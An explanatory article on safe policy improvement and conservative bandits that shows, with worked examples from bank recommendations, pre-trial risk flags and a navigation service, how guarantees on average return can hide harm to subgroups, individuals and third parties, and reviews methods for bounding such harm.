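# How no-worse-than-baseline guarantees on average return can hide harm to subgroups and third parties

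## What a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee promises

A no-worse-than-baseline guarantee limits the probability that a decision rule learned from data will turn out worse than the rule it replaces. An organisation already uses a known rule to decide, for example, which advertisement to show a visitor or which treatment to offer a patient. A learning algorithm uses records of that rule in use to propose a replacement. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, call such methods *safe policy improvement*. In this literature, "worse" means only a lower total of recorded reward, averaged over everyone the system serves. That average can stay the same while some of those people become worse off, and it excludes people whose outcomes are not recorded.

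### A bank replaces its recommendation rule

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses a month of records, about 200,000 visits, from a bank website that shows each visitor one of seven offers. The offer is picked by a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each offer given what the bank knows about the visitor. The *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of one visitor's rewards over all visits, with later clicks counting slightly less, as set by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, a visitor who clicks on the first and third visits yields a return of 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

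Write J for a policy's expected return. Theocharous and colleagues treat each user, rather than each visit, as an independent random draw from the site's population, so J is roughly the number of clicks per user. It averages over who turns up, over the policy's own random choice of offers, and over the luck in how people respond. The rule now in use is the *baseline policy*, and the average guarantee for its replacement reads:

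P( J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is a tolerance and δ is an error probability. Suppose the old rule earns 0.20 clicks per visitor and the bank accepts ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The new rule must then earn at least 0.19 clicks per visitor, and the procedure that produced it may fail to meet this requirement at most one time in twenty.

The 5 percent is the maximum chance that the algorithm produces a policy below the line, not the share of visitors left unprotected. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) explain in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* that the algorithm learns the policy from random data, so the policy itself is random too. If the bank could rerun its month of record-keeping many times, each rerun would yield different records and perhaps a different new policy, and at most 5 percent of the reruns would end with a policy below the line. Once a policy is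 in place, its J is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. No individual visitor's outcome appears in the inequality.

### Testing a candidate on held-out records

The most direct way to obtain the guarantee is to test the new policy before deploying it, using only logs of the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure that puts one fifth of the records in a training set and four fifths in a test set. It uses the training set to search for a single candidate policy that looks good and likely to pass the test.

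The logs only record what visitors did under the old policy, so importance sampling reweights their returns to estimate how the candidate would perform. Suppose the old policy showed a visitor the mortgage offer with probability 0.2, and the candidate would show it with probability 0.6. That visit contributes a factor of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If the offer shown on the next visit had probability 0.5 under the old policy and would have probability 0.25 under the candidate, the second factor is 0.5, and the visitor's whole return gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The average of the reweighted returns over the test set is an unbiased estimate of J(new), provided the old policy had some chance of making every offer that the candidate might make.

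An estimate of J(new) could be high by luck, so Thomas and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound, a number that J(new) exceeds with probability 1 − δ. They release the candidate only if this bound reaches a floor that the user sets, normally an estimate of the baseline's return. Otherwise the algorithm outputs "No Solution Found" and the old rule stays in place. They use the test set only once, because testing two candidates would give two chances to pass by luck and could raise the error probability to as much as 2δ.

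The paper gives three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the data beyond the model of the environment itself, but its bound is more conservative. In a test on artificial heavy-tailed data with an allowed error rate of 5 percent, it made no errors in 100,000 attempts per sample size. A t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data to see how much the mean varies) give tighter bounds that are only approximately valid, and the paper calls policies found this way "semi-safe". On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the concentration inequality method needed 900 recorded runs to improve the policy, or 400 with steps to limit overfitting.

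With an error rate of up to 5 percent allowed, the algorithm accepted a worse policy in under 0.6 percent of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a small gridworld or on a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data. The marketing curves average only ten trials, though. If each trial gave one chance to err, a method with a true error rate of 5 percent would make no errors in ten trials about 60 percent of the time.

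The promise is limited in two ways. First, it assumes that next month's visitors behave like last month's. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because behaviour drifts. Second, the guarantee weakens over repeated updates. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one worse policy over k updates at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05 this reaches 1 after twenty updates, so a bank that updates weekly has no guarantee over the whole series after twenty weeks, even though each single update keeps its own. Thomas notes that the bound might not be tight, so the true risk may well be lower.

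### Keeping the old choice where data are sparse

Importance weights multiply from visit to visit, so they vary widely when users return many times, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of visits. Another method is to build a model of the environment from the logs and optimise the policy inside it, but the model can be wrong about rare events. The baseline may have shown an offer to some kind of visitor only once or twice, and if one of those visitors happened to click, the model will overestimate how well the offer works for that group.

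Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, deal with this by a simple rule (their method goes by SPIBB). Count how often each action occurs in each state, the state being whatever the system knows about the situation. Where the count falls below a threshold N∧, copy the baseline's probability for that action. Give the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value. Their worked example has four actions, here relabelled as offers:

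| Offer | Estimated value | Old probability | Enough records? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |

Offer D has the highest estimate and Offer A the lowest, but because too few records support either estimate, D gains nothing and A loses nothing. A looser variant may cut A to zero. It did better in most of the experiments but has no proof.

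For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove the average guarantee with this tolerance:

ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

The square root measures how far the estimated model may be from the truth for well-sampled state-action pairs. It shrinks as N∧ grows, but halving it takes four times as many records. |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, which matter because the error bound has to hold for every well-sampled pair and all possible next states at once. A smaller δ also raises the term, but only through the logarithm. V_max is the largest possible return. The factor 1/(1 − γ) represents the planning horizon, over which small errors at each step accumulate. The 4 comes from adding the errors in the new policy's return and the baseline's, each of which has a factor of 2. The formula then subtracts the new policy's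 gain over the baseline in the estimated model. If that gain exceeds the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The error term is rarely small enough for the guarantee to be useful. In the paper's own gridworld, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest return of 1, the error term is about 128 when the threshold N∧ is 20 and δ is 0.05. The baseline there earns 0.4 and the best possible policy earns 0.6. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would require an N∧ of around 33 million. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested the provably safe algorithms and likewise found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

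So the practical case for SPIBB rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues ran theirs 100,000 times, each with a new dataset, and measured the mean return over the worst 1 percent of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the gridworld baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy. Even in its worst 1 percent of runs, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline, except that it fell slightly below when the threshold was low and the dataset had only ten trajectories. This is decent evidence that SPIBB is reliable across datasets, including unlucky ones. But each run is still scored only by its average return, and a run that scores well could include any number of users who do badly.

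Scholl and colleagues restate the SPIBB bound (without the estimated gain) for every state, not only the one where a trajectory begins. If the bank's state description separates pensioners from students, each group has its own bound, which a guarantee on the average alone would not provide. But the bound is just as loose for each state, and within a state it still averages over everyone who shares the same description.

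The same paper shows why claims of "provable" safety need checking. A softer version of SPIBB had allowed small departures from the baseline where data were sparse. Its inventors claimed to have proved it safe, and two later papers repeated the claim. Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof needs an assumption that fails, for any discount factor, in a very simple environment where one state leads with equal probability to one of many end states. They then repaired the algorithm and proved a guarantee for the repaired version.

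### Learning while serving customers

Both methods decide offline, from a finished log. Many services learn as they go instead, and then the trouble is the experimenting, since trying an unknown offer may cost clicks today. The standard model is the *bandit*, a learner that picks one action per round and sees only that action's reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new website content and cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. With α = 0.1, the constraint is:

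reward earned up to round t ≥ (1 − α) × reward the baseline would have earned up to round t, for every t

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds up a surplus by playing the baseline, which earns slightly more than the constraint requires, and uses that surplus to try other actions. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and the constraint requires 0.45, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untested action might earn nothing, which would leave that round 0.45 short, so the algorithm needs nine baseline rounds before its first experiment. As evidence accumulates, the worst case for a promising action improves, and trying it requires less surplus. The algorithm doesn't know the true averages, so it uses confidence bounds, and the constraint holds with probability 1 − δ over all rounds together.

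Kazerouni and colleagues extend this to the case where every round brings its own context, as in personalised advertising, where each round is typically a different visitor. The constraint still compares running totals, so the surplus from Monday's visitors can offset a loss imposed on Tuesday's. This suits a company watching its cash, but Tuesday's visitors get nothing from Monday's surplus, which is why some later work studies *stage-wise* constraints that must hold in every round.

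### Current practice

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two offline ideas for one-off choices between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. Its learner finds the policy that looks best on one half of the training data, then collects the others that do almost as well. Where any of these disagrees with the best one, the evidence is thin and the learner may abstain. A small bonus for abstaining controls how readily it does so. The baseline decides the cases where the learner abstains, much as SPIBB keeps the old probabilities where there are too few records. Finally, a hold-out test like that of Thomas and colleagues allows the combined policy to be released only if a lower confidence bound on its gain over the baseline is above zero. Because the learner tries several bonus sizes (five in the experiments), the test divides δ by their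 number to offset the extra chances of passing by luck.

Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline in no more than the permitted 5% of runs. With about 1,000 samples or more, it also improved on the baseline more often, and by more, than the older algorithms did. With 500 samples or fewer, a simpler method that tests only the policy that looks best did better. These are favourable conditions, since the simulation supplied the exact probabilities with which the old data had assigned treatment, and the confidence bound relies on a normal approximation that improves with sample size. Still, the error control seems to work as designed. It counts a policy as worse only if its average value is lower than the baseline's, so a policy that helped nine patients in ten a little and hurt the tenth would count as a success as long as the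 average rose.

### Three questions the average leaves open

Suppose the bank's records are representative, its test is sound, and the new policy actually earns more clicks per visitor than the old one.

Pensioners may click less than before while students click more. If the bank records age, it can check for this and require a separate test for each group before release. *Seldonian algorithms* formalize this requirement by returning a solution only if it passes tests of constraints set by the user. Such a test would not cover groups that the bank does not record.

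Identifying which individuals lose is harder, and better record-keeping does not solve the problem. A group's average can rise even though some members lose. The bank cannot identify those members by comparing outcomes, because it sees how each visitor responded to the offer they received but not how they would have responded to the other policy's offer.

The reward can also omit harm to third parties. The bank's reward counts clicks, so if the new policy sells more loans, the reward does not include the effect on a spouse who later shares the repayments. Theocharous and colleagues mention a theme park that overcrowds its attractions by recommending the same tour to many guests. Guests who never asked for a recommendation would stand in the same queues, but they would not appear in a log of accepted recommendations.

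## How average return can rise while a minority loses

A policy's average return is the sum of each group's average return, weighted by that group's share of the people served. If group g makes up a share p_g of users and earns J_g on average, then:

J = p₁·J₁ + p₂·J₂ + … + p_k·J_k

When a new policy replaces the baseline, the change in J is the same weighted sum of the changes in each group. Suppose every user of a service earns a return of 100 under the baseline. A new policy raises the return to 102 for 95 percent of users and lowers it to 80 for the other 5 percent. The average becomes 0.95 × 102 + 0.05 × 80 = 100.9, so the policy satisfies an average guarantee even though 5 percent of users lose a fifth of their return.

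### The largest loss an average allows

Suppose a minority of share p loses L per person while everyone else gains G per person. The guarantee, with tolerance ζ, requires (1 − p)·G − p·L ≥ −ζ. Solving for L gives the largest loss that the average can hide:

L ≤ ( (1 − p)·G + ζ ) / p

In the example, p is 0.05 and G is 2, so with no tolerance the limit is 0.95 × 2 / 0.05 = 38. The minority could fall to 62 and the average would still be 100. For a group of 1 percent, the same gain of 2 allows a loss of 198, more than these users had to begin with. If returns cannot go below zero, the guarantee gives such a group no protection.

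A small group can also lose much more per person than the tolerance on the average, because the tolerance is divided by the group's share, p. In the bank example, if a group of 5 percent went from 0.20 clicks to none and nobody else's clicks changed, the average would be 0.19, exactly the permitted minimum.

Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, compare two policies for a population split into equal halves. The first gives group A a gain of 4 and group B a loss of 2, while the second gives both groups a gain of 1. Both raise the average by 1, so a guarantee on average return does not distinguish between them. Jia and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the Average Conditional Risk, which is the share of the population in groups whose expected outcome is worse than under the baseline. It is 0.5 for the first policy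 and 0 for the second. This measure depends on which characteristics define the groups, and it does not show how much the losing groups lose.

An analyst can also check for losses without naming a group in advance. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) calculates the average effect in the worst-affected subpopulation of a given size, and identifies the smallest size at which the overall finding still holds. In the running example, that size is 55 percent. The worst-off 55 percent consists of the 5 percent who lose 20 each and another 50 percent who gain 2 each, so the losses and gains cancel out. Any larger subset of users gains on average, but a smaller one may lose.

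Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, applied a similar measure to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling. He found that the change would have a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial subpopulation, so the problem is not confined to invented numbers. The average within a group can also hide members who lose. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a group that a decision-maker would treat to maximize average welfare, although the treatment would harm 40 percent of its members.

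### When no group has to lose

The average return can also rise without any group losing. Suppose the policy can use group membership, can choose freely for each group, and doesn't have to take from one group to give to another. What it does for students then affects only the students' term in the sum, so the learner can maximize each group's term separately. Because keeping the baseline is always an option for each group, the policy with the highest possible average gives every group at least its baseline return. In the example, that policy would apply the new action to the 95 percent and keep the old one for the 5 percent, for an average of 101.9.

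A guarantee on average return still permits the minority to lose here, because it applies to whatever policy the learner finds, which may not be the best one. A learner that wrongly predicts how the minority will respond may propose the policy that earns 100.9. That policy passes the test because it beats the baseline's 100, even though a policy earning 101.9 was available. The minority's loss is avoidable in this case, but when one of the conditions fails, the higher average may be impossible without it.

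### Hidden membership

If the policy has no information that separates the two kinds of user, it has to give them the same action. Keeping the baseline for everyone earns 100 and switching everyone earns 100.9, so a learner that maximizes the average will switch everyone. It would do so for any minority loss below 38, the limit from the formula above. More data will not change its choice, because switching everyone does earn more on average.

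The minority's loss can also grow over time, because people who are badly served tend to leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models a system that does not know which group each user belongs to. The worse it serves users, the more likely they are to quit. A system that starts out serving the groups about equally well can become unequal if its developers keep minimizing average loss, because each user who leaves reduces their group's weight in the next round of training.

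Suppose half the minority in the running example leaves. The average over the remaining users rises from 100.9 to 101.4, although nobody is better off, and the largest loss that the average can hide doubles from 38 to 76. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that some common fairness rules not only fail to prevent this but can worsen a group's representation if they equalize something other than what drives users away. Both papers assume models of how people react to bad service, so they show that the spiral can happen but not how often it does.

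### Rules that are too simple

Public bodies often limit themselves to rules simple enough for the people affected to inspect. Such a rule may be unable to treat two groups differently even when all the relevant information is available.

Jia and colleagues use a simulation in which this happens. Each person has two characteristics, X₁ and X₂, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Treatment helps people for whom both are positive and harms everyone else, in each case by 2·|X₁|·|X₂|. The baseline treats nobody, and the new policy must be a straight-line cut-off, such as "treat if X₁ + X₂ is above c". No straight line picks out exactly the quarter of people who benefit. A direct calculation for this setup shows what the restriction costs:

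| Rule | Rise in average return | Share of population harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat exactly those who benefit (not a straight line) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Treat if X₁ + X₂ > 1 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Treat if X₁ + X₂ > 0.75 | 0.116 | 1.6% |

The cut-off at 1 is the best straight line that harms nobody. Lowering it to 0.75 extends the treatment to more people who benefit and a few whom it harms, and the average rises. So a learner that is limited to these cut-offs and maximizes only the average harms someone, even if it has unlimited data and observes both characteristics.

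Replacing the average with a fairness objective does not necessarily fix this. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) shows that when several groups share a single predictor, minimizing the worst group's regret (its shortfall from the best result it could have had) can leave another group worse off than under the baseline.

### A shared budget

A limited budget creates conflict even when almost everyone would benefit from support. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) studies who should receive support for college enrolment. Only 4 percent of the people in its data are estimated to lose from it, but the budget covers only half of the people in the data, so the planner has to turn away some who would have gained.

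Whether anyone loses relative to the baseline depends on who had appointments under it. Suppose there are 50 appointments and two groups of 50 people, and an appointment is worth 3 to a member of group A and 2 to a member of group B. The baseline gives each group 25 appointments, for a total value of 125. Giving all 50 to group A raises the total to 150 and leaves group B with nothing. The planner already knows everyone's group and gain exactly, so better information would not help group B.

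Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the Pareto frontier, the set of policies under which no group can gain unless another loses. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of policy learning, describes a method by Viviano and Bradic that considers only policies on the frontier and chooses among them based on fairness. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) takes a similar approach to environmental policy under a cost limit, and says Pareto optimality ensures that the policy does no harm. That claim is too strong if harm means falling below the baseline. Giving all 50 appointments to group A is on the frontier, because group B can gain only if group A gives something up, but group B has still lost everything it had. Protecting group B requires an explicit constraint on its return.

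### Few records of the minority

With too few records, a learner may choose a policy that is bad for a small group even when another policy would be good for everyone. Suppose a test set has 2,000 users, 100 of them from the minority, and that returns have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is about 0.45 for the overall average and 2 for the minority's average. If the minority truly loses 3 per person, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect the loss less than half the time. The overall average is more precise, but the minority's loss lowers it by only 0.15.

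In an example from Jia and colleagues, the estimated effect of treatment is 10 in one group, with a standard deviation of 10, and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A learner that considers only expected return treats both groups, even though treatment has roughly a 16 percent chance of making the first group worse off on average.

Laroche and colleagues' rule of copying the baseline where records are scarce guards against this error if the state description separates the minority from everyone else. The minority then keeps what it had but misses out on any improvement. If the minority shares a state with the majority, the majority's records make the count large, so the rule doesn't apply.

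Collecting more data reduces this kind of risk, but Jia and colleagues point out that the risk from real differences in how groups respond remains no matter how large the sample is.

### Pre-trial decisions in Dane County

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case in which several of these conditions occur together. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment helps judges decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. One part of it adds up points for things like a current violent offence, a pending charge or earlier convictions, and flags people with four or more points as being at elevated risk of new violent crime. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases before a single judge, who saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. New violent criminal activity followed in 109 cases.

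The flag is assigned without any randomness. Nobody with three points receives it, so there are no records of what would have happened if one of them had. That rules out the reweighting of old records that Thomas and colleagues use. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead consider every model of the outcomes that fits both the data and their stated assumptions. They calculate each candidate policy's average outcome under the model least favourable to it, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest. The baseline's average outcome is known from the data, so the chosen policy cannot do worse on average than the baseline, provided that the true model is among those considered and the baseline is among the candidates.

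With a finite sample, the guarantee holds only within a tolerance. One part of that tolerance is 14·C·√( log(1/δ) / n ), where C is the largest absolute value that any outcome's utility can have. For n = 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, this part alone is 0.56·C, which is too loose to be useful in practice, as is the SPIBB bound.

The resulting policy depends on how bad a violent crime is relative to an unnecessary flag. If it is less than 11 times as bad, the method, at a confidence level of 80 percent, raises the threshold from four points to six, which eliminates 95 percent of the flags. If it is at least 11 times as bad, the method keeps the old threshold. When Ben-Michael and colleagues weighed violent crime against the judge's decision to set cash bail, rather than against the flag, they found no change they could call safe at any level of statistical confidence.

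One paper defines a policy as safe if it does not lead to worse outcomes on average, but notes that "this does not guarantee that outcomes are not worse for subgroups". According to the paper, requiring safety for each subgroup would be more equitable but might limit how far overall welfare can improve.

The caveat matters in practice here. The assessment uses age but not race or gender, so the policy cannot set different thresholds for groups defined by race or gender. Its integer points also limit the rules it can express. Some of the data are thin. In the table that turns two other risk scores into a release recommendation, only two or three cases with a cash bail recommendation have one of the lower scores. These limits do not show that any group in Dane County would lose under the new threshold, but the safety proof would hold even if one did.

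### Harm from experimenting

A bandit can also cause harm while it is still learning, before it settles on a policy. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that a minority can do worse simply because a majority uses the same system.

The measure is regret, which is the reward that the best available actions would have earned minus the reward that the algorithm earned. *Minority regret* is the part that falls on minority users. The *group externality* is minority regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone minus minority regret when it serves everybody. It is negative if the minority would be better off without the majority.

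Their example is a navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5 percent, one in twenty can reach both bridges and the rest can reach only the bottom one, so only 0.25 percent of all users have a choice. The expected reward is 1/2 on the better bridge and 1/2 − ε on the other, where ε = 1/√T and T is the total number of users.

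The service runs LinUCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and picks the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option collects more trials. With the majority present, the top bridge has far more trials, so the algorithm sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to learn about it. With the minority alone, most trials are on the bottom bridge and the same drivers go over the top. Minority regret then depends on which bridge happens to be better:

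| | Top bridge better | Bottom bridge better |
|---|---|---|
| Minority alone | stays below a constant | grows at least as fast as √T |
| Majority present | grows at least as fast as √T | stays below a constant |

All the harm in this result comes from exploration. The earlier conditions don't explain it, because the algorithm knows which group each driver belongs to, the bridges have no capacity limit, and sending everyone over the better bridge they can reach is best for both groups.

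Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. With ε = 1/√T, the gap between the bridges is so small that even T trips are not enough to tell reliably which is better. An algorithm that does well when the top bridge is better must therefore do badly when the bottom one is. If each case is equally likely, any algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least as fast as √T, and no algorithm can always match the better of LinUCB's two results.

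The losses are small. With a million users, ε is 0.001 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice. If the algorithm sent all of them the wrong way, together they would lose 2.5 of about 1,250 units of reward. As T grows, the total loss grows but the loss per affected driver shrinks. These losses are measured against the best bridge, so the drivers might still do better than under whatever rule the service used before.

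The harm nearly disappears if users' situations vary enough, because a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that currently looks best, then learns what it needs from ordinary use. Raghavan and colleagues prove that its minority regret is within logarithmic factors of the best any algorithm could achieve, whether or not the majority is present.

### The reply about long horizons

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the planned number of users grows. They fix the gap instead and let the service run indefinitely. Drivers with no choice keep supplying data on both bridges without incurring regret, and eventually the algorithm can tell which is better. Regret then grows more slowly than log T when everyone uses the service. If the bottom bridge is better,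 a minority on its own would incur regret each time it tried the top one. Its total regret would grow in proportion to log T, so in the long run the majority's presence can only help it.

Baek and Farias accept that the majority can hurt the minority early on, but they count any loss that grows more slowly than log T as insignificant. Whether that is reasonable depends on how long the options stay the same. Telling apart two bridges whose rewards differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trips, which is also the length of the example by Raghavan and colleagues. A road network may last long enough for Baek and Farias's argument to apply, but a news site that replaces its articles every day may never get past the early phase. A person who uses a service only once, near the start, gains nothing from its later accuracy.

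Baek and Farias also show that sharing a system can leave a group with no benefit even in the long run. In their simplest case, groups A and B share one poor option, and each also has a better option of its own. B's own option is better than A's, so a member of B gives up more reward by trying the shared option than a member of A does. An algorithm that minimizes total regret therefore leaves nearly all the experimenting to A. They prove that under any such algorithm, the group with the less rewarding best option gains nothing from sharing, at least on the log T scale. It does no worse than it would alone, but the other group benefits from its experimenting.

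They also used a reward model fitted to past patients' records to calculate how the burden of experiments would fall on three racial groups in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Compared with the results if each group learned alone, minimizing total regret cut group B's regret from 74.8 to 5.6, but group C's only from 78.6 to 71.1. A fairer division of the experiments reduced group C's regret to 54.0 and raised group B's to 25.4, while increasing total regret by about 1 percent.

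## Why individual harm cannot be read off outcome data

Comparing average outcomes under two policies can reveal a loss to a known group, but not to an individual, because each person experiences only one of the policies.

In a randomized trial, random assignment makes the groups under the two policies alike on average, so the difference between their success rates is a fair estimate of the average effect. But each participant's outcome is observed under only one policy. Even a trial with unlimited participants, which would give both success rates exactly, would leave open how many people did worse than they would have under the other policy.

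### What two success rates allow

Take an outcome that is either a success or a failure, such as whether a patient recovers. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, defines the *fraction negatively affected* as the share of people who would succeed under the baseline but fail under the new policy. Suppose a trial finds that 50 percent of people succeed under the baseline and 60 percent under the new policy. Each column of this table describes 100 people who would produce exactly that result:

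| | No harm | Outcomes unrelated | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed under both | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Succeed only under the new policy (helped) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Succeed only under the baseline (harmed) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Fail under both | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The limits come from simple counting. Anyone whom the new policy harms would succeed under the baseline, so there can be at most 50 such people. They also fail under the new policy, and only 40 people do. The lower limit is zero because the success rate rose. Had it fallen from 60 to 50 percent, at least 10 people in 100 would have to be worse off. With μ₀ for the success rate under the baseline and μ₁ for the rate under the new policy, the general rule is:

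max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning every value between them fits the data, so no analysis of the same two rates can narrow them. An average guarantee with no tolerance ensures only that μ₁ is at least μ₀, which makes zero harm possible without making it any more likely. The range is narrower for rare outcomes. If 2 percent of a website's visitors click under the baseline, at most 2 percent can lose a click.

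### How covariates narrow the range

Kallus tightens the bounds with covariates, the characteristics that the analyst has on record for each person. He applies the rule separately to people who share the same covariates and then averages the results. Suppose the people in the example fall into two equal halves that an analyst can tell apart:

| | Success under baseline | Success under new policy | Possible harm |
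|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10% | 40% | 0–10% |
| Second half | 90% | 80% | 10–20% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 5–15% |

The overall success rates have not changed, but the range of possible harm has narrowed from 0–40 percent of people to 5–15 percent. The lower end is now above zero because success in the second half falls by 10 points, which can happen only if the policy harms at least a tenth of that half. The lower bound therefore counts only harm that shows up as a loss in some group's average. If the analyst keeps the baseline for the second half and switches only the first half to the policy, overall success rises to 65 percent and neither half loses on average, but the switch may still harm up to 5 percent of all the people.

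Kallus proves that the range of possible values for the share of people harmed shrinks to a single number only if, for practically everyone whose treatment changes, the covariates predict with certainty what would happen under at least one of the two policies. In his simulation with seven covariates, the range runs from 0 to 50 percent when the covariates predict nothing and narrows toward 25 percent as they predict outcomes almost perfectly, a level of accuracy that few real datasets approach.

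Kallus's case study returns to the French experiment on job-search counselling, this time to bound the share of people harmed rather than to measure average effects. The change is from private to public counselling, and the outcome is whether a job seeker finds work within six months. Without covariates, the lower bound on the share harmed is zero. With them, both the lower bound and its lower confidence limit are above zero, so some people who would have found work in that time under private counselling must fail to do so under public counselling. Moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling also harms some of them by the same test. These results show that some people are harmed, but not that the share is large, and Kallus describes the covariates as "somewhat uninformative".

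The net loss in any group is a valid lower bound on the harm, so the finding does not depend on a correct model of who gains and who loses. If the model is poor, the analyst will pick a group whose net loss is smaller than it could have been, and the bound will be too low but still true. Analysts cannot use these bounds to identify the people harmed. They can only describe the groups whose average outcomes fall, and some members of those groups will have gained.

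### Conformal policy learning

Even when harm can't be measured exactly, a cautious learner can limit the largest amount of harm consistent with the data. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* does this for decisions about whether to treat a person. The user sets a limit α, and the method guarantees that the probability of a new person being treated and harmed by the treatment is at most α. With α = 0.1, the expected number harmed among 1,000 new people is at most 100.

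The method first uses part of the data to predict each person's chance of success with and without treatment. It then ranks people by their predicted gain divided by the largest harm rate that Kallus's bounds allow for them. The remaining records serve for calibration. A treated person who failed might have succeeded without treatment, so the method marks that record as possible harm. It does the same for an untreated person who succeeded, since treatment might have made them fail. Everyone else is in the clear. For a new person, it computes:

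p = (1 + possibly harmed people ranked as high or higher) / (1 + all calibration records)

It treats the new person if p is at most α and the predicted gain is positive. With 199 calibration records and α = 0.1, p is at most α when no more than 19 possibly harmed people rank at or above the new person, because (1 + 19)/200 = 0.1.

To see why the guarantee holds even when nobody knows whom the treatment would harm, imagine all 200 people in a line, with everyone it would harm at the front, in order of rank. The new person comes from the same population as the others and is equally likely to stand anywhere, so the chance that they are among the first 20 is at most 10 percent. If the treatment would harm them, the method can treat them only if they are among those 20, because the possibly harmed people include everyone who would be harmed.

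Marking every possible harm would exaggerate the total, so for each kind of person the method calibrates on either the treated or the untreated records, whichever are predicted to contain fewer possible harms. The count then matches Kallus's upper bound if the predictions are accurate. With poor predictions, the method treats fewer people or selects them badly, but the limit still holds.

The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome, new people from the same population as those in the original data, known probabilities of treatment, as in a randomized experiment, and no effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome. With observational data, the limit holds only approximately and in large samples, provided that either the model of who got treated or the model of outcomes is right. In simulations where both models were wrong, harm could exceed the limit by a moderate amount.

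The limit applies to the share of all people who are harmed, not the share of treated people who are harmed. A policy that treated 2.5 percent of people at random would satisfy a 2.5 percent limit even if it harmed everyone it treated. The permitted harm could also fall mostly on one group. For a limit that holds within a particular group, the paper suggests calibrating on records from that group alone.

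In simulations with 500 to 2,000 records and a 10 percent limit on harm, the method stayed close to the limit, while three alternatives far exceeded it. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the simulations linked each person's outcomes under the two treatments in the most harmful way the success rates allow, which is the case the method is designed for. One of the alternatives assumes that people who do well under one treatment tend to do well under the other, and another makes no attempt to limit harm.

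The paper also applies the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Success means a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation, and people in the control group had a neutral chat instead. Harm would mean that someone ended at 50 or above after the persuasive conversation but would have ended below it after the neutral one. With a limit of 2.5 percent, the results for the 667 people in the test set were:

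| | Treat everyone | Conformal policy | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 667 | 605 | 0 |
| Estimated ceiling on harm | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Estimated success | 27.4% | 25.4% | 10.0% |

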